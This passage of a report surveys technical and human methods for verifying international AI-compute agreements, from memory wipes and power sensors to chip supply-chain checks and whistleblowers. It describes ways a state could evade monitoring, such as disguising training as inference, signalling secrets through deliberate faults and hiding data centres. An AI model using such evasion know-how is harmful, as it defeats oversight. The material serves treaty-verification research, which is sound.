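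In this model, cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. If a government would gain 10 units from a secret training run and lose 100 if exposed, any detection probability above 10% should deter it.

A covert adversary has to stay hidden every time it cheats, whereas an attacker in ordinary computer security can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. If each month of cheating carries an independent 20% risk of discovery, the chance of going undetected for a year is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Adding different kinds of checks lowers that chance further, even if each check is imperfect.

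However, a government can rehearse its attack on a copy of the equipment and use it on the real system only when it works reliably. The monthly risks would then not be independent, because an attack that worked in January would probably work in February too. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer at the same time. He also warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can plausibly blame a failed check on a malfunction.

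The model doesn't apply to a government that is prepared to be caught. If a state expected one secret training run to give it a decisive military advantage, the gain might outweigh any penalty. It could also leave the treaty openly and disconnect the taps, though the other parties would at least know.

### Proving that memory is empty

Taps record data as it moves, so they could miss a forbidden model that a server keeps in its memory and works on between approved jobs. A memory wipe is meant to rule this out. The Prover fills the server's memory with numbers that look random, and the Verifier asks for the numbers at locations the Prover can't predict. If the memory still held a secret model, some of the numbers would be missing.

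The Prover might try to recalculate a missing number when the Verifier asks for it. To prevent this, the test makes each number depend on a long chain of earlier hashes, and the Verifier sets a deadline too short for anyone to repeat the chain. All connected devices have to do the test at the same time, or the Prover could move the secret model from one to another.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes Amodo Design's first experiments. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the method filled more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes of main memory and all of an attached disk. The team then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200s. In a simple version of the method, filling 130 gibibytes would have taken about 61 hours, because most of the hashes are only intermediate steps. Dividing the memory into chunks greatly reduced the work.

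From these speeds, the team estimated that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. Amodo scaled up these estimates from results on smaller equipment and did not wipe a GB200. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 mebibytes a second once its fast cache was full. The team hopes to speed up wiping by writing to several disks at once or keeping the disks separate from the AI servers.

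A monthly wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 0.1% of a server's time, and one of 24 hours would take up more than 3%. Neither figure includes the time for the Verifier's questions, which the team hadn't yet calculated. The team expects the memory it can't wipe, such as the space for basic software, to be less than 1 gibibyte. A gibibyte could hold a model with about two billion weights if each is compressed to four bits, so a wipe could rule out a hidden copy of a leading model but perhaps not of a small one.

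### What the power cable reveals

A Verifier could also clamp a sensor around a GPU's power cable, out of reach of the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with one Nvidia H200, taking 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings of ordinary work included training and inference on 17 AI models, as well as 25 other workloads, such as leaving the GPU idle.

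The software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise while the GPU was updating the weights, because it spends much of that time waiting for memory and draws less power.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways, and tested whether the software could detect each disguise after learning from the other three. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The exception was again LoRA mixed with large amounts of inference, which it detected between 48% and 88% of the time.

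An extra rule that looked for the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after studying the disguise, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the software would handle a new disguise. They also tested only one GPU, with models of up to 21 billion weights.

A meter on a whole data centre would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip, but its readings would be easier to misclassify. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three methods of recognising training from power readings. It included five kinds of work that only resembled training, such as inference with requests arriving in regular waves. All three methods labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the methods also missed roughly half the cases of training in which the chips don't work in step.

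A sensor on each chip may not fully solve this problem. An operator could have a GPU perform the weight update and then discard the result, which would produce the same power signature without training anything. Doing this on many machines could make real training hard to identify.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using power readings only to check that a data centre is still running an approved job. An inspector would review the job's code and record its power use, and a sensor would then check that later readings matched. This gives the Verifier a specific pattern to compare against, but it works only for jobs that change little from day to day. The paper also warns that operators could probably fool many simple sensors by slowing training by about 20%.

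Independent teams are only beginning to test whole systems by attacking them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one group will build verification equipment and another will try to break it. The company aims to estimate how much computing an H100 does, to within 10%, from its power use, and to detect network traffic above an approved level.

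## Can rival states trust the hardware that does the checking?

Suppose the United States and China agree to put monitoring equipment in each other's AI data centres. American officials would worry that Chinese engineers had altered the equipment in Shanghai so that it reported only permitted work. Chinese officials would worry that the equipment was copying their model weights, or that officials in Washington could use it to shut the data centre down. If either government built the equipment alone, the other would have good reason to reject it.

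Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the Prover and the Verifier are each a government working secretly with all of its domestic companies. An assurance from Intel or Huawei would then be no more trustworthy than one from the company's own government.

The Prover can tolerate much less leakage than the Verifier. If the Prover found a hidden channel around the Verifier's equipment that carried one kilobit a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The Prover could still send a short answer to a military question, but the Verifier might accept that risk. If the Verifier's equipment had access to the Prover's secrets and the same hidden channel, it could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly notes that a secrecy scheme that is reasonable for road-traffic statistics may be impractical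 for state secrets.

### Checking a chip from design to packaging

A Verifier can't establish that a chip is honest by asking the chip. It needs evidence about how the manufacturer made it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by Ilhan, Withers, Gietz and Harack, surveys the attacks that could happen between design and the end of manufacturing, and the available defences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* picks out three of these attacks:

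- **Design:** Chip designers buy many ready-made circuits from other companies. A supplier could hide an unwanted function in one of them, and the factory would then faithfully copy it into every chip.
- **Fabrication:** A factory adds impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. By changing the dopants, it could alter what a circuit does without changing its layout.
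- **Packaging:** Someone could seal a different piece of silicon, called a die, inside an ordinary-looking package.

Engineers call a malicious change of this kind a hardware Trojan. Software updates can't remove one, because it is part of the physical chip.

Engineers can test a chip by giving it many inputs and looking for wrong outputs, but this can miss a Trojan that is activated only by a rare signal. If the signal were one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Engineers can also measure the chip's power use and timing, since extra circuits affect both. This works best on large Trojans, but researchers have shown that a Trojan can be small and hard to trigger.

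Inspectors can also look inside the chip. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS project uses this to photograph finished chips with fairly cheap cameras. According to LWN, a technology news site, the pictures can confirm that a chip has the right number of processor cores and amount of memory. This check would expose most substituted chips, but not a change to a few transistors.

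Electron microscopes show much more detail. All About Circuits describes an experiment on four chips, made with 28-, 40-, 65- and 90-nanometre processes. One team made small changes to the chips' digital layouts to stand in for Trojans. The other team took thousands of images of the chips' lowest layers and compared them with the layouts. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. Manufacturers make leading AI chips with much finer processes. A change to the dopants could also escape this comparison, because the chip would still match the layout.

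The microscope team had to prepare the chips with mechanical and chemical treatments, so inspectors could use this method only on samples. As with random checks of AI jobs, sampling would probably find a change to a whole production run but miss a few altered chips meant for one building. If a factory altered only ten chips in a batch of 100,000, a random sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one.

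Comparing a chip with its blueprint also requires a blueprint that can be trusted. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from Flashbots, a company that researches secure hardware, raises the questions of where such a blueprint would come from and why a user should believe whoever examined the chip. Shavit suggested that designers use open-source roots of trust, so that a Verifier who distrusted the designer could at least read the design. The Verifier would still need to check whether the factory had followed it.

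Companies at different stages of chip production could also collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, examines how serious a threat different groups of colluding parties would pose. Most chip designers depend on factories abroad. A designer can inspect the factory's work, but this offers no protection if both answer to the same government.

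*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that international inspectors review chip designs, test a few randomly chosen chips, watch the factories with cameras and interview employees. It rates factory inspections as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors could probably count chips and notice an unauthorised production line in that time, but recognising a harmful change among a factory's secret process settings would be much harder.

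Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. Neutral organisations would carry out the checks, and methods of sharing data privately would help overcome the industry's secrecy. Setting priorities makes the task more manageable, since inspectors under a treaty might need to examine a few thousand monitoring devices far more closely than millions of AI chips. But the layers would have to catch different attacks. If one test misses dopant changes, adding another that also misses them doesn't help.

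### Three ways to protect the checking equipment

Even an honestly made device will spend years in a building that the Prover controls. Researchers have proposed sealing it so that nobody can tamper with it, guarding it so that tampering would be noticeable, or having each side build its own device and comparing the results.

| Approach | What it assumes | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
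| Tamper-proof enclosure | Nobody can get inside without destroying the device's secrets | The Prover can't look inside either | Designs and early prototypes, but apparently no public test against a state laboratory |
| Tamper-evident device under guard | Interference leaves traces, and honest people look for them | Seals and guards can't reveal a flaw that was there from the start | Long experience with nuclear inspections |
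| Separately built devices | The devices don't share a flaw, and both sides can inspect the links between them | A fault in one device can block the result | Research prototypes of some parts |

A **tamper-proof enclosure** would suit chips that nobody can visit regularly, but today's trusted execution environments don't provide one. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explores chips that would resist physical attack and require no trust in the manufacturer, partly by using tiny manufacturing differences between chips to protect secrets. This work is still at the research stage.

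Ansari points out that no single protective boundary surrounds Petrie's thousands of security blocks. A flexHEG has only one security processor, which is easier to enclose, but an attacker who gets past it defeats the whole scheme.

Baker and colleagues see a more general problem with putting the checks on AI chips. To make the checks more secure, a manufacturer might have to delay or replace the whole chip. A hardware expert also told the researchers that companies are very hard to persuade to give up performance for security. Separate checking equipment avoids this conflict because its designers can make it slow and simple.

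An enclosure also does little to ease the Prover's fear of spying, because the better it keeps people out, the less the Prover can learn about what is inside. The two governments could build and seal it together, but each would have to trust the electronics when they sealed it, so they would still face all the difficulties of checking a chip.

Ansari thinks **tamper evidence** is the right standard for governance hardware. He compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which aims to detect violations rather than make them physically impossible. A broken seal, for example, gives inspectors a reason to ask questions.

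Cankaya agrees that seals are useful but would not leave them unguarded. He doubts that engineers will soon, if ever, be able to guarantee that a highly capable state can't defeat a seal unnoticed, partly because nobody knows everything such a state can do. In his plan, cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch who entered the data centre, which devices they touched and whether anyone had moved the monitoring cables. Other sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and send the Verifier only an alarm.

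Inspectors would also make random checks of seals and optical parts. They might take a glass splitter to a laboratory and cut it open, so the equipment should let them swap in a spare without stopping the data centre. A Verifier might recruit a guard to smuggle out secrets, so Cankaya suggests teams of guards from different backgrounds who watch each other.

**Separately built devices** do not require a chip that both sides trust. In Cankaya's evaluation facility, and in the Secure Gateway Device, each side relies on its own processor and on optical parts that both can inspect. To hide a violation, a Prover would have to make the Verifier's processor produce believable false results, because switching it off would leave results missing, which would attract attention.

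Cankaya advises researchers to give up, for now, on general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. He proposes that each side trust only chips that its own country made and assembled. This is demanding because one Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, so two computers with different brand names could contain processors from the same factory. The most sensitive parts only compare data and control what gets out, so a country could probably make them with older technology. The third party in the scheme would still need its own chip industry or a supplier that both rivals accepted.

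Engineers have built parts of such systems. In TrustGuard, a small "sentry" sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world and repeats the processor's arithmetic before letting a result out. Cankaya reports that the prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for a mathematical proof that it does what its designers intended. SAFER PATH runs a program on several untrusted processors under the control of a small trusted one. Its prototype used 30 identical processors on one FPGA, so it showed that the arrangement works but not that processors from different suppliers would protect against a common flaw.

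Aircraft and trains also use several computers that check each other. Experience with them suggests that this design guards against accidental failures, because unrelated computers rarely break in the same way at the same moment. But an attacker can spend years looking for a flaw that the computers share. If every device used the same networking code, for example, one mistake in it could let an attacker defeat all of them.

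Nobody has worked out how the parties would install the devices, supply their power or protect the link that carries an alarm to the Verifier. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's proposal, objected that the parties would at least need a trustworthy way to track chips, to rule out hidden data centres. Cankaya accepted the point but left it out of scope because he expects the solutions to be more political than technical.

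A guarded room containing separately built devices seems the best choice for a treaty between rivals, because neither side has to prove that a complicated chip is harmless. Sealed enclosures may be more useful for exported chips scattered among thousands of buyers, where permanent guards would be too expensive and the standard of proof is lower.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. They can check whether a container holds a real warhead by measuring the radiation it gives off, but detailed measurements could also reveal how the warhead works. The country that owns the warhead therefore wants to hide the measurements, and the inspectors want to be sure that nobody has rigged the detector.

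Arms-control researchers responded with a device called an information barrier, which takes the secret measurement and releases only a yes or a no. Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect fully. TRIS uses custom hardware for one operation on a compressed radiation measurement. His evaluation facility works similarly, but with tokens and model weights instead of radiation readings.

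These devices are useful precedents because they show that engineers can design a check that addresses both sides' fears. They also show how simple the electronics may have to be, given that one review Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

An AI check is harder than CIVET's task, which is to answer one narrow question about one object. That question hardly changes from year to year. A data centre handles billions of requests, and the Verifier may want to know whether any of them served a forbidden purpose. The Verifier's software has to read text, run large models and change when the rules change. This makes it more complicated, which gives attackers more places to hide something.

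Computing is also harder to classify than nuclear activity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* points out that computing power has many more civilian uses than nuclear weapons material does. Undeclared plutonium is suspicious in itself, but an undeclared computing job may be ordinary civilian work, such as weather forecasting. The IAEA is therefore a better model for seals, inspections and the handling of doubtful findings than for the software that would examine AI jobs.

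### One false alarm a day

Cankaya expects a treaty system to screen millions of jobs a day, even if it checks only a small sample. Suppose it makes one million checks a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly reporting a violation. The system would average one false alarm a day, with none on about 37% of days and two or more on about 26%.

Now suppose that one side is cheating and causes one genuine alarm a month. Investigators will receive about 31 alarms that month, each with about a 3% chance of being genuine. If the Verifier treats every alarm as a violation, the treaty will collapse within a week. If it dismisses them all as technical faults, the cheater no longer has to fear exposure, which is the deterrent Cankaya's covert-adversary model relies on.

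The easiest response is to repeat the check. A cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory is unlikely to flip the same bit again, so a second run will usually give the right result. If every error were random and independent, two false results in a row would happen about once in a million days. But repeating the check can't distinguish a software bug from a false statement by the Prover about which model it used, because either can produce the same wrong answer every time.

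Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of investigations that always ends with a finding of either error or malice. He leaves the steps open, but they might look like this:

1. The same computers repeat the check.
2. If the problem remains, each party's computers run it with separately written software. A bug in one program should then show up on only one machine.
3. If the machines agree that something is wrong, the Prover supplies more technical details inside the isolated facility, such as software versions and batch sizes.
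4. If those don't explain it, inspectors examine the servers and cables involved.
5. By a fixed date, the parties record a finding and its consequences.

Each step reveals more of the Prover's secrets, so most alarms should end at the first or second. The deadline matters because a government that had cheated would benefit from endless technical argument. The final step is the hardest to design, since no technical rule can force a powerful state to accept a finding against it. Cankaya cites the mistaken US claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

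Separate devices make a false accusation less likely but cause more disagreements. If three machines each make one independent error per million checks, a million checks a day will produce about three disagreements a day. A result leaves Cankaya's facility only if all three machines agree. The Prover's machine could block an incriminating result by disagreeing, so the parties would need to treat repeated disagreements as suspicious.

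The Verifier's machine could also send a message by failing on purpose, with an error meaning 1 and no error meaning 0. At one bit a day, it could send out a 256-bit key in less than nine months. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate, above which an investigation would begin. The limit would have to be low enough to make such signalling useless, but high enough to allow for ordinary breakdowns.

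*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates the ordinary failure rate from Meta's record of 419 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, which is about one for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 hardware failures a day. If failures were independent, the daily number would typically vary by about ten, so nobody would notice if the operator faked five more. Over 100 days, however, the 500 faked failures would stand out, because the expected total of 9,600 would typically vary by only about 100.

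That works only if the parties know the normal rate very accurately. A 10% error in the estimate would amount to 960 failures, almost twice the number of fakes. Meta's figure comes from one training run and may not apply to other chips or to inference. The parties would probably need a trial period to learn how often their own equipment failed, although an operator who expected to cheat later could fake extra failures during the trial.

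### The dispute over Nvidia's chips in China

Suspicion can also stop a buyer from accepting a chip. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways to enter or control a device) in the H20 AI chip. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits.

The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also cited claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but its announcement included no technical evidence of a back door.

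Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a fuller statement opposing back doors and kill switches. He argued that these built-in controls would give hackers a target. He distinguished them from optional software that the owner controls, such as a service for finding or wiping a lost phone.

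The accusation against Nvidia could help China persuade companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia had sales to protect by denying it. The lack of published evidence is a good reason to doubt the accusation. Still, Nvidia could not easily prove its denial to a suspicious government, because no test can show that a modern chip contains nothing hidden.

The regulator's announcement drew on proposals and expert opinion, so a feature can damage trust before anyone installs it. This matters to supporters of location checks, who usually present them as harmless. A check based on timed replies is much less threatening than an off-switch, because the owner can record the messages or disconnect the chip.

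This distinction may not reassure a foreign buyer. The manufacturer signs the firmware for both features, and an update could add a licence check to a chip the buyer had accepted with only a location check. Publishing the code would help if the buyer could confirm that the chip was running it and could refuse later changes. But a regulator trying to stop smuggling would not want buyers to have the power to refuse every update.

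IFP expects verification hardware to increase trust, so that sellers could export chips more widely while protecting their intellectual property. This is plausible for a hospital that chooses the feature and receives the evidence itself, but less so for a Chinese company whose chip would send evidence to the US government. That company could look for chips without the feature. If it found them, Nvidia would lose a customer and the US government would not learn what the company was running.

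## How long would deployment take, and which chips would escape it?

Inspectors with permission to enter data centres could start counting AI chips within months. Chips that securely report their own work would take years to arrive, and millions of older chips would still be running then. Estimates of the delay vary partly because some proposals work on those older chips and others require new ones.

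### Two sets of readiness ratings

Ansari rated his 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from "technology readiness levels", which engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and nobody has a clear plan for building the "speculative" ones.

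His summary table puts eight of the 20 in the top category, at least in some form. Governments and cloud companies already do most of these, such as keeping billing records, metering electricity and controlling exports. Physical inspection is the only one of the eight he classes as verification. He considers on-chip operation counters, proofs of training and off-switches among the most important for a treaty, but all three still require R&D.

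*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, rates the feasibility of each mechanism and estimates how many years it would take to design and implement. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. "Low" means a project is politically intractable or technically very difficult. Scher and Thiergart assume governments everywhere respond as urgently as the US did to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call the figures quick, preliminary estimates and have low confidence in most of them.

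| Mechanism | Ansari, April 2026 | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips in a data centre | Currently deployable | High, under 1 year |
| Registry of chips and their owners | Near-term | High, under 1 year |
| Location checks by timed replies | Near-term | High, 2–4 years |
| Trusted execution environments | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–5 years |
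| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Chips with built-in limits on links to other chips | Speculative | Medium, 3–5 years |

The two sets of ratings rank the mechanisms in much the same order and differ most on the last row. Ansari points out that nobody has published a bandwidth limit that would stop a leading training run but allow ordinary scientific computing. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long the chips would take to build if governments wanted them.

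The sources differ on location checks because they assume different potential cheaters. Ansari relies on the IAPS estimate for a cheap software method on existing chips. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that would spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they doubt that the keys in existing chips would be safe from it.

Both ratings draw on the same small literature, so their agreement is weak evidence. The ratings can also go out of date quickly. Ansari is cautious about trusted execution environments partly because of an earlier report that Nvidia's protected mode didn't support jobs on several GPUs. Two months after his paper, Asad and Grunseid reported training models on eight GPUs with that mode on, though leading developers use many thousands.

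### Firmware, retrofits and new chips

A firmware update is the quickest way to change chips that are already in use. Scher and Thiergart think such updates could add operating licences to some of these chips in one to three years. But they consider the licences very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state, and would add security cameras to reveal tampering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also says that current AI chips probably aren't secure enough to resist states.

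A retrofit adds equipment, such as a flexHEG's security processor and sealed enclosure, to an existing chip or server. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop the equipment and another year to manufacture and install it. Engineers would need physical access to every chip, so someone would have to find the chips first.

The job has grown since they made that estimate. In late 2024 they put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a total of 20.2 million chips produced. That is close to the world total implied by Epoch AI's estimates, which are in H100-equivalents, so it may measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips. If there were 20 million chips, with eight in each server, a retrofit would need 2.5 million enclosures. Installing them all in a year would require almost 7,000 a day.

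Sensors are simpler to install, but Baker and colleagues think that precise measurements might require one for every chip. Using one sensor for each rack of 72 chips would reduce the number of sensors from 20 million to about 280,000, but the readings would have larger errors.

New chip designs can have stronger protection built in. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to five years, including the time for new chips to make up most of the world's computing capacity.

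### How fast would new chips outnumber old ones?

Ansari expects a longer wait of "6 to 8+ years". He takes his figures from *Secure, Governable Chips*, the 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, which estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for the mechanisms to become widespread enough. Those estimates add up to five and a half to eight years.

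If companies started in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that governments can impose such features only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips. He sketches one scenario in which this leverage fades by about 2032 and another in which it lasts until about 2036. Even the fastest schedule would barely meet the 2032 date. But both scenarios are illustrative, and he doesn't calculate the dates from factory output.

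The four years for deployment can be checked against the growth of the world's chip fleet. Suppose that AI computing capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, every new chip has the feature, and nobody retires an old one. After *t* years, total capacity is *g*ᵗ times what it was at the start, and the old chips provide this share of it:

older share = *g*⁻ᵗ

The two chip counts give a rough value for *g*. If "low millions" meant four million in November 2024, the count grew about 2.6-fold a year to reach 20.2 million by July 2026. Starting from three million gives 3.1-fold, and starting from five million gives 2.3-fold. The counts may use different units or cover different chips, so the table shows a range.

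| Yearly growth factor | Older share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, new chips would provide 84% of it after two years, half the time Aarne and colleagues allowed. This faster turnover may explain some of the gap between Ansari's total and the two to five years that Scher and Thiergart expect. Scher and Thiergart also assume extraordinary political will, which probably explains much of the rest.

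The old chips remain even as their share of the fleet shrinks. Twenty million H100-equivalents could form 200 clusters of 100,000, each able to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Unequipped capacity also grows while engineers design the new chips, and at the same growth rate it would increase about sixfold over a two-year design period. Rapid growth therefore helps new designs spread, but every year it adds to the chips that a retrofit would have to cover.

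Retiring old chips would reduce their share faster, provided someone destroyed them. A chip is harder to trace once its first owner sells it.

### Which chips would never get the feature?

The calculation assumes that every new chip is equipped. If only a fraction *p* of new capacity has the feature, the share without it is:

unequipped share = 1 − *p* × (1 − *g*⁻ᵗ)

With *g* at 2.5 and *p* at 90%, 24% of capacity is unequipped after two years, instead of 16%. That share falls to 12% after four years and never drops below 10%.

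Chips made in China could account for much of that remainder. If the US imposed a feature through Nvidia and TSMC, Chinese designers using Chinese factories wouldn't have to include it. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of how good Chinese chips are. One describes China as "generations behind" in key areas such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, while another finds that its chips are close to matching recent Western designs.

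The rule itself could also lower *p*. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own chip development. Under a treaty that China had joined, by contrast, Chinese factories could build the feature in and foreign inspectors could check that they did.

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is only about 2% of the 20.2 million total, but it is enough for four clusters of 100,000 chips each. Expiring licences wouldn't stop these chips, because they don't need a licence to run, and nobody can retrofit a chip without knowing where it is.

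*How to Catch a GPU* uses production records to link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and a loose one, because there is no reason to think that all these chips are in one place. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or how it is being used.

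### Hidden sites and scattered training

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but even a site that large can't be ruled out with full confidence if its operator actively hides it. Scher and Thiergart put the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. They report that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for three years, the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts.

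*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a hidden underwater site could support training on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions, because large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance. A finished site would be hard to detect, though ships and crews coming to build or repair it might give it away. Technicians could reach the machines more easily in a mine, and more easily still in an ordinary industrial building, where nobody would notice normal deliveries and staff coming to work.

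Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres worldwide.

Tracking chips also helps if a developer spreads one training run over many small sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 chips in total, but each site would draw only about 6.5 megawatts. About 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate, so sites this small would attract less attention.

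Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can produce models that keep up with the leading ones. A state might still accept slow training if it had no faster way to train in secret.

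### When the same model needs fewer chips

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 of the same chips in two years and about 140 in six, when Ansari's fastest schedule would end. The trend may not hold for six years, but Scher and Thiergart think automated AI research could speed up these gains.

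A fixed limit would miss a growing number of capable models as this happened. Developers can also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. Lowering the limit would cover many harmless users and add far more chips to check.

Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a particular AI capability out of reach forever. They would instead use it to oversee the newest models, so that governments could understand the dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap. This aim is more realistic and would only require monitoring those with the most computing power.

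Rules on AI research are harder to check than rules on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers secret AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to such research with a notable physical presence, and it needs relatively few of them.

### Six layers of checks

Because any one technology could fail, Baker and colleagues recommend six separate layers of verification. Three use hardware and three rely on people.

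| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | A design flaw could mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Traffic doesn't match the declared jobs | Tapping every link would require redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Chips use more power or time than the declared jobs need | Measurements are imprecise |
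| Whistleblowers | Someone involved reports it | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts conflict | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages expose it | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Each layer is meant to cover declared and undeclared computing by itself. But the hardware layers cover hidden data centres less independently than the table suggests. They rely on chips or servers that lock themselves when used against the rules, or on records that follow each chip from the factory. Neither helps much with chips that disappeared before the system began, so finding them would depend mainly on people.

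Baker and colleagues judge a system by its weakest part, because a cheater will look for the easiest way around it. If a system had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden job in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheater would build a hidden one, and better chips would not raise the chance of finding it.

### What people could find

Large AI projects involve many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them did. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18%.

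Real people don't decide independently, and a government would choose its team for loyalty. If AI did more of the engineering, fewer people might also need to know. Baker and colleagues expect some people would still need to, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres.

For whistleblowing to work, employees need to know what their employer has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest showing them some of these declarations in confidence and holding regular in-person meetings between employees and the Verifier, so that an employer can't easily keep a potential whistleblower away. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage people to come forward. Domestic legal protection, which US lawmakers have proposed for AI whistleblowers, wouldn't help an engineer whose own government had ordered the violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests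 offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Interviews can draw information from people who did not mean to reveal any. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes interviewing cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers. A technician might describe cooling equipment for twice as many chips as the operator had declared. The paper also recommends sting operations, in which investigators pose as traders to catch people dealing in unmonitored chips. Because interviews might also expose trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit interviewers to an agreed list of questions.

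Intelligence agencies can look for payments for chip rentals, follow recruitment of specialists, or intercept messages without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. A country with weak intelligence services might rely on the US to watch China and on China to watch the US, though it would have to judge any accusation without seeing all the evidence.

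These methods also protect the hardware checks. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many employees would know about it. Similarly, a state that built a data centre under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one before.

### Inspectors instead of unfinished technology

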